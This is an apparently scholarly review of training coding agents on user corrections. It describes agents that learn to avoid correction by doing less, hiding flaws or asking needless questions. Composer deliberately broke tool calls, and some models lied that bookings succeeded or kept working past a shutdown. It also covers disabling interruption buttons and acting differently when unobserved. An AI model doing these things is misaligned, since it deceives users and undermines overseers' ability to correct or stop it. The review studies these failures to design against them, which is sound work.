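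The token advantages suggest why critiques worked better than reference solutions. A reference solution uses different notation and phrasing from the model's attempt, so it lowered the probability of nearly every token in the attempt, even when the attempt was correct. The critique penalised mainly the tokens near the mistake. It had to repeat the correct steps, because when it only called a step correct, the step's tokens still lost probability.

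For the parser task, this is a reason not to use the programmer's finished patch as the hint, since training would also penalise the agent for choosing other variable names. The programmer's sentence is closer to a good critique because it concerns one action, but it doesn't mention the thirteen steps that were fine. Kara and Ersoy's results suggest that the hint should also restate those steps, although nobody seems to have tested this on long coding sessions.

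### Training in production at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its own model, Composer, on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good.

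The short cycle keeps the data almost entirely on-policy, so users' reactions concern the version that Cursor is about to update. This avoids much of the problem with pooling a year of corrections. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is still noisy and that training makes progress only with large batches. A company with many users can average out noise that a developer with a few hundred sessions could not.

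Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in a live A/B test. With the improved model, agent edits remained in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Cursor's post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. The improvements are modest, but this is the most realistic evidence available because it comes from real users doing their own work. The test doesn't show that the model understood users better, since people also complain less when an agent is faster or attempts less. At one point Composer did learn to avoid risky edits by asking questions instead.

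This pipeline turns reactions into rewards, so it makes little use of what users say. Cursor uses text more directly to train Composer 2.5. For the previous model, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extra rewards for good coding style and communication, and penalties for faults such as unfinished to-do lists. *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that rewards alone can be too imprecise because a single session can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward.

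Cursor's solution is to insert a hint at the faulty turn. Suppose the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and carries on successfully. Cursor goes back to that turn and adds a reminder listing the available tools. The reminder lowers the model's probability of calling the wrong tool and raises its probability of calling a valid one. Training moves the model towards these probabilities for that turn only, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole session.

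In the parser task, the hint would go in just before step 14. Steps 1 to 13 would stay as they were, so the agent wouldn't learn to skip its investigation. The developer would still have to find the right turn for the hint, and a hint at step 14 wouldn't correct a bad plan made at step 11. Cursor says it used the method for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but it doesn't report how much the hints contributed or say that any came from users' corrections. The post shows that the technique is practical at production scale, but it gives little evidence of how well it would work with what users actually type.

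### Whose sessions developers use

These methods all require permission to use people's sessions, and the projects above got their data in different ways. WildChat, the source of many of the chats, gave people free access to a chatbot in exchange for their logs. The Qwen developers used sessions from engineers at their own company. Cursor uses interactions with its released product, but Jackson and colleagues don't say which customers' sessions Cursor uses or what those customers agreed to.

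Kleine Buening and colleagues call for transparency and consent, and warn that if a model learns from users' replies, users could deliberately steer it towards unsafe behaviour. Permission also affects what a model can learn, because a shared model won't learn from customers' corrections if the company leaves out their sessions.

### Training a separate model to intervene

A developer can also leave the agent as it is and train a second model to correct it. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built HiSentinel, a system that checks each action before the agent carries it out. It can allow the action, send the agent back with advice, or pause and ask a person for missing information or permission. HiSentinel tries to predict when stepping in would help the agent finish the task, whereas Guo and colleagues' web-browsing model predicted when a person would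 step in.

The training data consist of 6,923 actions from coding sessions, about a third of them from SWE-chat. GPT-5.5 labelled most of the actions after seeing what happened next, and human reviewers rejected about a quarter of the interventions it proposed. HiSentinel can't see the future when it's running, so the researchers used a form of hindsight distillation. A large teacher model learned to judge each action with the rest of the session in view. A much smaller student, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, then learned from the teacher while seeing only the session up to that point. In simplified form, the student minimises

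L = −log p(y | x) + λ · m · KL(teacher ‖ student)

Here x is the session so far with the proposed action, y is the correct label, KL measures how far the student's judgement is from the teacher's, and λ sets the teacher's weight. The switch m is 1 only if the teacher was right and seeing the future made it more confident in y. Otherwise m is 0, and the student learns from the label alone.

With the larger student, a Qwen3-Coder agent solved 22 of 50 bug-fixing tasks instead of 15. On 100 tasks with important details missing, it solved 33 instead of 23. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger agent, solved 33 of the 50 tasks instead of 30, and 61 of the 100 instead of 58. In the first of these tests, HiSentinel intervened 242 times, and the researchers judged 109 of the interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful.

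It's less clear how much the hindsight contributed. When the teacher couldn't see what happened later, the agent solved 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 22. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same drop, from 22 to 18, when they changed only how the system reused earlier computations, which altered a few of its decisions. With so few tasks, a difference of four could easily be chance.

HiSentinel also learned little about what particular users want, because most of its labels came from GPT-5.5's assessments of what would help finish the task. It might stop the agent from rewriting tests if that looked likely to cause a failure, but it would have no basis for stopping it if the tests were going to pass and the programmer just didn't want them changed.

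Meta gets some of the same benefit without training a model. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a prompted language model checks on a coding agent every few steps and inserts advice if the agent is ignoring instructions, going in circles or misusing its tools. Users don't see the advice. In a 15-day live test, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with Wink than without it, and the agent used 5.3% fewer tokens. The share of tool calls that failed also fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, which is some evidence that engineers intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

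## How agents can learn to avoid being corrected

When Meta added a second model to advise its coding agent, engineers intervened less often and fewer tool calls failed, so the agent was probably working better. A fall in corrections is hard to interpret without a second measure such as failed tool calls. Users correct an agent less when it makes fewer mistakes, when its mistakes are harder to notice, or when it attempts less, and a penalty for interventions rewards all three.

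### Three ways to halve the number of corrections

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and 20 of them are flawed. The user notices half of the flaws and corrects each one they notice, so there are 10 corrections and 10 uncaught errors. In general,

corrections = n · f · d

uncaught errors = n · f · (1 − d)

where n is the number of actions, f is the share that are flawed, and d is the share of flaws that the user notices. With a penalty of −1 per correction, the agent's total reward is −n · f · d. Halving any of the three factors therefore improves the reward by the same amount.

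| Change | Corrections | Uncaught errors | Sound actions | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 80 | −10 |
| Half as many flaws | 5 | 5 | 90 | −5 |
| Half as much noticing | 5 | 15 | 80 | −5 |
| Half as many actions | 5 | 5 | 40 | −5 |

Only halving the flaws improves the work. If the user notices half as much, the agent makes the same mistakes as before and five more of them go uncorrected. If the agent acts half as often, it leaves half the work undone. A developer could easily mistake that last change for progress, because an audit of the finished work would find five hidden errors, the same number as for the agent with half the flaws.

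The penalty can even give a higher reward to an agent that does worse work. If 30% of an agent's 100 actions are flawed but the user notices only 15% of the flaws, the agent gets 4.5 corrections and leaves 25.5 uncaught errors on average. Its reward is −4.5, which is higher than the −5 for the agent that halved its flaws.

A developer could instead penalise corrections per action. An agent that does half as much would then gain nothing, since 5 corrections in 50 actions is the same rate as 10 in 100. But it could halve its rate by adding 100 harmless actions, such as rereading files, to the original 100. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem with a measure of code complexity, where a model can improve its score by splitting code into artificially small functions.

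The same penalty can lead to any of these changes, and which one the agent learns depends partly on what it can already do. Making fewer mistakes takes new ability, while almost any agent can stop early or ask a question, so doing less is probably often the easiest change to learn.

### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, describe the problem more generally. They represent a supervisor by a function φ(s, a), the probability of an intervention when the agent takes action a in state s. The intervention rate of a policy π is then

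I(π) = E[φ(s, a)]

where the average covers the states and actions that the policy visits. Usually many policies share the lowest possible rate, and the penalty gives no reason to prefer one of them to another.

How much this matters depends on when the supervisor intervenes. If the supervisor intervenes whenever the agent departs from the single best action, only the best policy avoids interventions. If the supervisor objects only to one disastrous action, nearly every policy that avoids that action does equally well at avoiding interventions, including useless ones. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative when the policies with the lowest intervention rate all do about equally well at the real task.

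One experiment used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land safely. In one version, a simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. Luo and colleagues' method RLIF, which trains a policy to avoid interventions, produced craft that stayed away from the ground, so they drew no interventions but never landed. Another method used the same stops but also kept the policy close to its original behaviour, and it learned to land, which shows that the stops contained useful information.

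RLIF also did worse when the supervisor reacted late. In another test, the supervisor gave a much more informative signal, objecting to any action that was sufficiently worse than the best one. RLIF's craft landed successfully 62% of the time when the supervisor reacted at once, but 1% of the time when the reaction came 32 steps late. At delays of 4 to 20 steps, the results were noisy, ranging from 27% to 46%. Pushback that a coding agent receives after its turn can come just as late.

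Removing the penalty for interventions doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to avoid them. When Pronovost and colleagues set the penalty to zero but treated each intervention as the end of the task, the policy still learned to avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. An agent that can get no more reward after an intervention has a reason to prevent one. A developer of coding agents could create the same incentive by accident, for example by rewarding sessions whose tests pass at the end and ending each session at the user's first correction.

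### Two cases at Cursor

These simulations used simple tasks and artificial supervisors, but similar problems have come up in a commercial product. Jackson and colleagues describe two such problems in their 2026 post on training Composer from users' reactions.

The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from Composer's training data. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

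Suppose, for illustration, that success earns +1 and failure earns −1, so a task with a probability p of success has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Discarding an example with a broken call has roughly the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. A broken call is therefore better than an honest attempt whenever p is below 0.5, which fits the pattern Cursor saw. Training can make broken calls more common without rewarding them directly, because when it makes failed attempts less likely, part of the lost probability goes to broken calls.

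Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the invented numbers, a broken call now earns −1, so an honest attempt is better on any task with some chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor discovered the problem.

In the second case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't count against it. Cursor couldn't just penalise questions, because it wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous.

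A sensible reward would stop favoring extra questions at some point, since a user who wants code eventually gets tired of answering. According to Jackson and colleagues, a quirk of the reward function kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply without a correction. They don't describe the quirk, but a reward would behave this way if it scored each edit against the average edit and treated a question as average. Suppose Composer makes three kinds of edit, which succeed 90%, 70% and 50% of the time. The average is 70%, so a question scores higher than the riskiest kind. Once Composer stops making those edits, the average rises to 80%, and a question also scores higher than an edit that succeeds 70% of the time.

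Cursor caught this case through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of how often Composer edits code. Cursor then changed the reward function so that the editing rate stabilised, though the post gives no details of the change.

In terms of the earlier example, both cases lowered n, the number of real attempts. Neither shows Composer making its mistakes harder to notice.

GitHub had a milder version of the same problem with an earlier product, its Copilot code suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. Programmers have little reason to reject a suggestion that adds almost nothing. GitHub added other measures, including how many of the suggested characters programmers keep.

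### Training on users' approval

Rewarding approval creates much the same incentive as penalising complaints. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this incentive with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with ordinary safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model rated the conversations as those users would. The researchers then trained the chat model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs.

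The conversations covered four situations: a user tempted by something harmful, a user who wants to book a trip, a user deciding whether to try something risky, and a user with political questions. The researchers set up the ratings so that bad behaviour could earn approval. At first the model behaved well in nearly all of these situations, but it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

The booking task is the closest to agent work. The booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model told them about the error. After training, the model often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it discouraged the user from booking at all, or carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. The false claims made the failure harder to notice, and discouraging the user let the model avoid attempting the task.

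In a variation on the first situation, only 2% of users approved of harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to treat everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity were no different from the original model's. An average over all users can therefore hide serious harm to a few.

Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data stopped the trained model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. Adding safety data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on its harmful encouragement, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data.

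This study shows what behavior an incentive can produce, but not how often real users create one. Williams and colleagues chose situations where they expected trouble, and they call the ratings in one of those situations unrealistic. They found the same pattern in models with up to 27 billion parameters, but all are small and old by current standards.

Evidence from real users came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this reward probably contributed to the sycophancy by weakening the main reward, which had limited it. The update combined several changes, so the case doesn't show how much of the effect came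 from the ratings.

Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta isolated the effect better in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Meta's chatbot lets people react to a message with a heart, and they trained a reward model to predict these reactions. Then they trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this reward had, and randomly assigned each user to one version.

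| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages that say "bye" get about twice as many hearts as the average message. The chatbot with the highest weight learned to end conversations that the user hadn't finished. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. At the highest weight, the chatbot's score from a separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 16%.

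Composer learned to ask too many questions and Meta's chatbot learned to ask too few. The behaviour depends on what the particular reward favours, so a developer can't watch for one typical sign of this kind of failure.

There is less evidence from studies with real people that training makes mistakes harder to notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that after RLHF, models became better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, without becoming better at the tasks. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs may account for much of this result. In the question-answering task, for example, the training code cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the answer. When Chandna and colleagues corrected the bugs in one experiment,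 they found no evidence for the original claim. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people.

### Reinforced and planned avoidance

An agent could come to avoid corrections in two ways. In reinforced avoidance, some of its behaviour happens to draw fewer corrections, and training makes that behaviour more common, whether or not the agent understands why. In planned avoidance, the agent understands that someone is supervising it, predicts what that person would correct, and chooses its actions to prevent the correction.

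Reinforcement alone can change an agent's behavior a great deal, even if the agent doesn't know that corrections exist. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains an agent to imitate its own uncorrected sessions. At first the agent asks a needless question instead of doing the work in 5% of sessions. Users correct 20% of those sessions and 50% of the others. Sessions with needless questions therefore make up 7.8% of the uncorrected sessions, and after one round of training they make up 7.8% of all sessions. If users keep reacting in the same way, the share reaches 59% after seven rounds and 85% after ten.

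*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among the answers the reward model scores highly than among the original model's answers overall. Before any training, a developer could apply the same test to correction avoidance by checking whether sessions with needless questions or unfinished work are more common among high-reward sessions than among all sessions.

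Reinforced avoidance has good support. The policy that learned to keep the lander off the ground was a small network with no concept of a supervisor, so an agent can learn to avoid correction without planning. Meta's chatbot repeated a pattern already common in messages with hearts. Reinforcement would explain Composer's behavior as well as planning would. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" how to avoid negative rewards and broke its tool calls "deliberately", which sounds like planning, but they report only what it did.

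The evidence for planned avoidance is much weaker. Williams and colleagues asked one of their trained models to write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning almost always included a justification of harmful advice as good for the user, quite often a willingness to manipulate them, and in rare cases an openly harmful motive. This suggests some strategic thinking about users, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. The model was also trained without written reasoning, so its explanations may have been after-the-fact justifications for behavior it had already learned.

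A model that plans to avoid correction would also need to recognise when someone is supervising or testing it. In the Sequoia Capital interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that Composer can sometimes tell whether its environment is simulated or real, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Cassano worked on the model, but his remark isn't backed by published data, and it concerns simulated environments rather than users who might object.

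Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also deliberately built a model with a hidden aim, to test methods for finding such aims. The model, released in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, exploits the biases of reward models and conceals that it does so. Their work shows that a language model can behave this way, but not that ordinary training on corrections would produce such a model.

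None of this shows that a model planned to avoid its users' corrections. The model that encouraged only 2% of users had learned to tell them apart, but ordinary reinforcement can teach an agent to respond differently to different cues, so selective behaviour is not enough to show planning. Stronger evidence would be an agent that changed its behaviour as soon as it received new information about its supervision, in a situation unlike any it had trained on.

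If avoidance is only a reinforced habit, changing the reward and training further should remove it, as seems to have happened at Cursor. If the agent is instead planning to avoid corrections, it might behave well under the new reward for the same reason it avoided corrections under the old one, so fewer bad sessions would be weaker evidence that the problem was gone.

### When fewer interventions mean better work

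Luo and colleagues designed RLIF to make a policy avoid interventions. If people intervene when the agent does badly, the agent can avoid interventions only by doing better, and it may even outperform the people who intervene.

They support this with a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, V that of the trained policy, V_ref that of the policy the supervisor uses as a standard, and V_exp that of the supervisor's own actions after taking over. The trained policy can therefore rely on the better of the last two policies. In the final term, ε measures how often the trained policy departs from them, and δ is how much worse an action must be before the supervisor objects. With ε at 0.1 and the discount γ at 0.99, this term is 1 for a strict supervisor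 with a δ of 0.1, and 10 for a lenient one with a δ of 1.

The bound assumes RLIF's fixed intervention rule, which depends only on how bad the agent's action is. In the earlier numerical example, this rule would keep d, the share of flaws the user notices, constant. Doing nothing when there is work to do would also count as a flaw. The agent could then reduce corrections only by reducing its flaws, which is what the developer wants.

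This is a reasonable description of a robot that works in full view of an attentive operator. In RLIF's simulated pen-turning task, interventions became rarer as the success rate rose. People also seem to object to idleness, since the supervisors that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied tended to take over when a robot stopped making progress. The supervisor in the lander experiment objected only to fast descents near the ground, so it would not intervene if the craft never came down.

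The argument is much weaker for a coding agent that works while its user is elsewhere. How much the user notices then depends on how the agent does the work, and an agent that attempts less may look cautious instead of idle. Even in robotics, developers don't always rely on interventions alone. *Res-HIL* penalizes interventions, but it also rewards the robot for completing the task and penalizes it for failing, so the robot doesn't get more reward by doing nothing.

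### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor accepts that reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted, is a bigger risk when training on live use. But Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to hide there. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, but real users complain when their work isn't done. Each attempt to cheat then becomes a kind of bug report that helps Cursor improve the reward.

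*The Verification Horizon* partly supports this. The Qwen developers consider users the most faithful judges of whether an agent has done what they wanted. They also consider users' feedback relatively hard to game, because it reflects whether the work was useful. But they argue that prolonged training on any imperfect measure inevitably leads to reward hacking, and users' reactions are an imperfect measure too.

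The Qwen study also shows that simulations can expose cheating if developers look at more than the score. Qwen's developers filtered out unreliable tasks and monitored everything the agent did in each attempt at a coding problem. Across three benchmarks, the share of problems the agent solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share it solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

Cursor's argument holds best when users can see the failure, dislike it, and have some effect on the reward. A coding agent that keeps asking questions instead of editing meets the first two conditions, since its user can see that the work isn't done. But the reward didn't reflect this at first, and Cursor found the problem through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that a higher reward means a better model only if the reward captures what users want.

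The argument fails when users like the behaviour. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update, a small live test suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Wider use had made the problem clear by the end of the first weekend, but the ratings that OpenAI had planned to rely on had not revealed it.

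Better prediction of users' reactions wouldn't have solved the problem at Meta either. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts users gave. Han and colleagues suggest using this score to help decide which versions to release. Yet in their live test of three versions, the one with the most hearts was also the one that kept saying goodbye. It looked like the best version by number of hearts, and they noticed the problem by reading its responses.

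Users also can't expose what they don't notice. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants handed in most of the tasks with hidden defects unresolved and were usually confident in the result. Some changes are too small for any one person to see. A user of Meta's chatbot would hardly notice "bye" appearing in 2.8% of responses instead of 0.7%, although the difference is obvious across a million prompts.

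Longer tasks will affect how well Cursor's argument holds. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because users would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. That should make it harder for an agent to gain by leaving work undone. It would help less in the parser task, where an agent that rewrites the tests can deliver a complete result that passes every test.

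## Training designs that reduce the incentive to avoid correction

A correction can reduce an agent's reward through an explicit penalty or by stopping a course of action that would have earned more. Early research on removing the incentive to avoid correction focused on the second kind of loss.

### Safe interruptibility

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Going outside therefore earns about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though the boxes outside matter more to its owner. The person did not mean the shutdowns as criticism of the robot's choice, and the robot learns to avoid them only because they reduce its reward.

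Safe interruptibility is the property that an agent learns neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's formal version, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's policy π with another policy, π_INT, such as standing still:

INT(π)(a | s) = θ · I(s) · π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a | s)

I(s) indicates whether to interrupt the agent in state s, for example because an operator has pressed a button, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect. θ starts below 1 so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 during training. The agent is safely interruptible if it eventually chooses the actions that would be best with no further interruptions.

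Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it estimates future reward. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both move their estimate Q(s, a) towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Q-learning estimates an action's value using the best action available in the next state, so the estimate doesn't change if an operator forces a worse one. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, even a forced one, so an interruption lowers its estimate for the actions that led to it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, one route gives a reward of 1 per step but passes a point where an interruption can make the agent lose a step's reward. Another route gives 0.9 per step and has no interruptions. With a discount γ of 0.5, the first route is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if they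 happen at least half the time, while the second is worth 1.8. Q-learning therefore learns to take the first route, and Sarsa learns to take the second.

A small change fixes Sarsa by making its update during an interruption use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. The proofs for both algorithms assume a finite world that the agent can keep exploring and a reward function that is already correct.

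Most reinforcement learning for language models uses policy gradients, which make each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. If an interruption removes that reward, the preceding actions become less likely, much as they would under Sarsa. Orseau and Armstrong did not settle whether such methods have an equally easy fix.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested both kinds of algorithm in a small simulated warehouse. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 point per step. On the way it must cross a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it in place until the 100-step episode ends. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour to press a button. A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on a small code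 change that made the agent learn from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had proposed.

Even an algorithm like Rainbow would not solve the problem for corrections, because it still learns from an explicit penalty, as the off-policy method RLIF does. In another of Leike and colleagues' test environments, the agent loses 30 points for taking a shortcut if a supervisor is present and nothing otherwise, and it can see whether the supervisor is there. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was away.

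An agent can also discourage interruptions without tampering with a stop button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The passenger in the front car often brakes, which slows both cars, but never does so when the other car is close behind. The car behind therefore learns to follow too closely, and the passenger becomes afraid to brake. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm would not prevent this, because each car also learns from interruptions of the other. For cars that can detect interruptions, the paper proposes removing the affected observations from the training data. Teams of coding agents could have a similar problem if one agent's work made it disruptive to stop another.

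There is some evidence that language models can continue past a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 still answered later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers, three models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. These models are now old, and they may simply have prioritised the task. The experiment doesn't show that training on interruptions caused the behaviour, but it suggests that developers should state plainly that the user may stop the agent.

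### Why indifference is not enough

A developer might try to make an agent indifferent to interruption by leaving interrupted sessions out of the training data. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce its own bias. Suppose a risky method succeeds half the time, and the user interrupts whenever it is failing. Without those sessions, the method appears to succeed every time, so training favours it over a careful method that succeeds in 80% of sessions.

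Another option is a compensatory reward, an earlier idea of Armstrong's, which gives an interrupted agent the reward it would have expected without the interruption. Suppose a passing test suite earns a reward of 1, and the agent in the parser example has a 90% chance of getting the suite to pass by rewriting the tests. When the programmer stops it at step 14, it receives 0.9. The agent loses nothing by being stopped, but it also gets nearly the full reward for the behaviour the programmer objected to, so it would have no reason to stop rewriting tests. The amount also has to be accurate, because an agent that gets too much will seek interruptions and one that gets too little will avoid them.

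Compensation suits the warehouse robot because rain has nothing to do with whether the boxes are worth fetching. But the programmer's interruption is evidence about what the agent should do, and an agent trained to ignore interruptions would waste it.

Thornley (2024) shows in *The shutdown problem* that indifference is also hard to achieve in theory. His theorems suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent a shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when they lose something by doing so. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes his proposed solution, an agent with no preference between longer and shorter trajectories. Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and that the arguments for the problem's difficulty support fears of a catastrophe only with further assumptions.

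### Learning from the content of a correction

A developer can resolve much of this tension by separating the content of a correction from the act of stopping the agent. The content changes what the agent is rewarded for, but being stopped does not reduce its reward.

In the parser example, the developer could train a reward model on the correction "leave the tests alone, fix the parser" and then apply it to every session, including those where nobody objected. In the earlier example, an intervention penalty favoured quick, single-command test edits, which users catch 5% of the time, over slower, visible ones, which they catch 30% of the time. If the reward model instead gives −1 to any unwanted rewriting of tests, both kinds of edit earn −1, and the agent gains nothing by hiding them. Leike and colleagues similarly suggest that a learned reward could apply a supervisor's wishes when the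 supervisor is absent.

This works only if the reward model detects less visible forms of the behaviour. If it misses half of the quick commands, they earn −0.5 on average and the agent again has an incentive to use them. The reward model should examine the full record of commands and file changes, because the agent's summary may leave out what the user missed.

How the supervisor intervenes may also matter. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents could disable their supervisor so that she no longer interrupted their reward. At one reward setting, agents often disabled a supervisor who stopped them, and did so in all five runs of each version. The probability that they disabled a supervisor who corrected them rounded to zero. This fits the idea that agents have less reason to resist a correction that lets them keep earning reward, but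 a simulation this simple is only weak evidence about coding agents.

Hindsight distillation comes close to separating the content of a correction from the stop itself, because its update doesn't depend on how much reward the agent lost by being stopped. A stop without any feedback has little effect because it gives the agent nothing to learn from.

But hindsight distillation can still favour mistakes that users don't notice, because it learns only from corrections that users make. Suppose an agent makes visible test edits in 40% of sessions, uses the quick command in 10% and repairs the parser in the rest. In each round of training, visible edits become 30% less common and quick commands 5% less common, in line with how often users catch them, and parser repairs replace them. After five rounds, visible edits occur in about 7% of sessions and quick commands in about 8%. Unwanted edits have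 fallen by more than two thirds, but over half of those that remain are the kind users rarely notice. The result would be better if the model generalised from "leave the tests alone" to both kinds of edit.

Combining methods can also bring the penalty back. OpenClaw-RL, for example, uses both hints and scores from users' replies, and scoring complaints negatively again gives the agent an incentive to prevent them. The distillation studies measured benchmark results or how quickly agents learned preferences, so they don't show how often hidden mistakes increased.

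### The off-switch game

An agent that is trying to do what the user wants, but is unsure what that is, has its own reason to accept a correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies this with a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is how much the human values the result, which the human knows and the robot doesn't.

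For example, suppose the agent in the parser task doesn't know whether the tests are out of date. Updating them is worth 10 if they are and −10 if they aren't, and doing nothing is worth 0. The table shows the agent's expected payoff from updating the tests at once and from asking the programmer first.

| Agent's confidence that the tests are out of date | Acts at once | Asks, programmer never errs | Asks, programmer errs 10% of the time |
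|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 60% confidence, asking is much better because the programmer will block the update if it would do harm. At 95%, asking has little left to gain, so even occasional mistakes by the programmer make acting at once better. When the stakes are equal, as they are here, the agent should ask only if it is more likely to be wrong than the programmer is.

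Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always chooses correctly, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also consider a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

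Δ = σ² · E[π̇] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π̇ measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow the action responds to its value, and P(correction) is the probability that the human overrides the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the first term, but only if the human's decisions track the action's value. Otherwise the robot would treat the off switch like a random power cut. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

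Developers can't stop an agent from avoiding correction just by making it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. In one set of simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Keeping a strong incentive to wait reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Yet *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with an imperfectly rational human, some uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave its off switch alone.

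### Objections to relying on uncertainty

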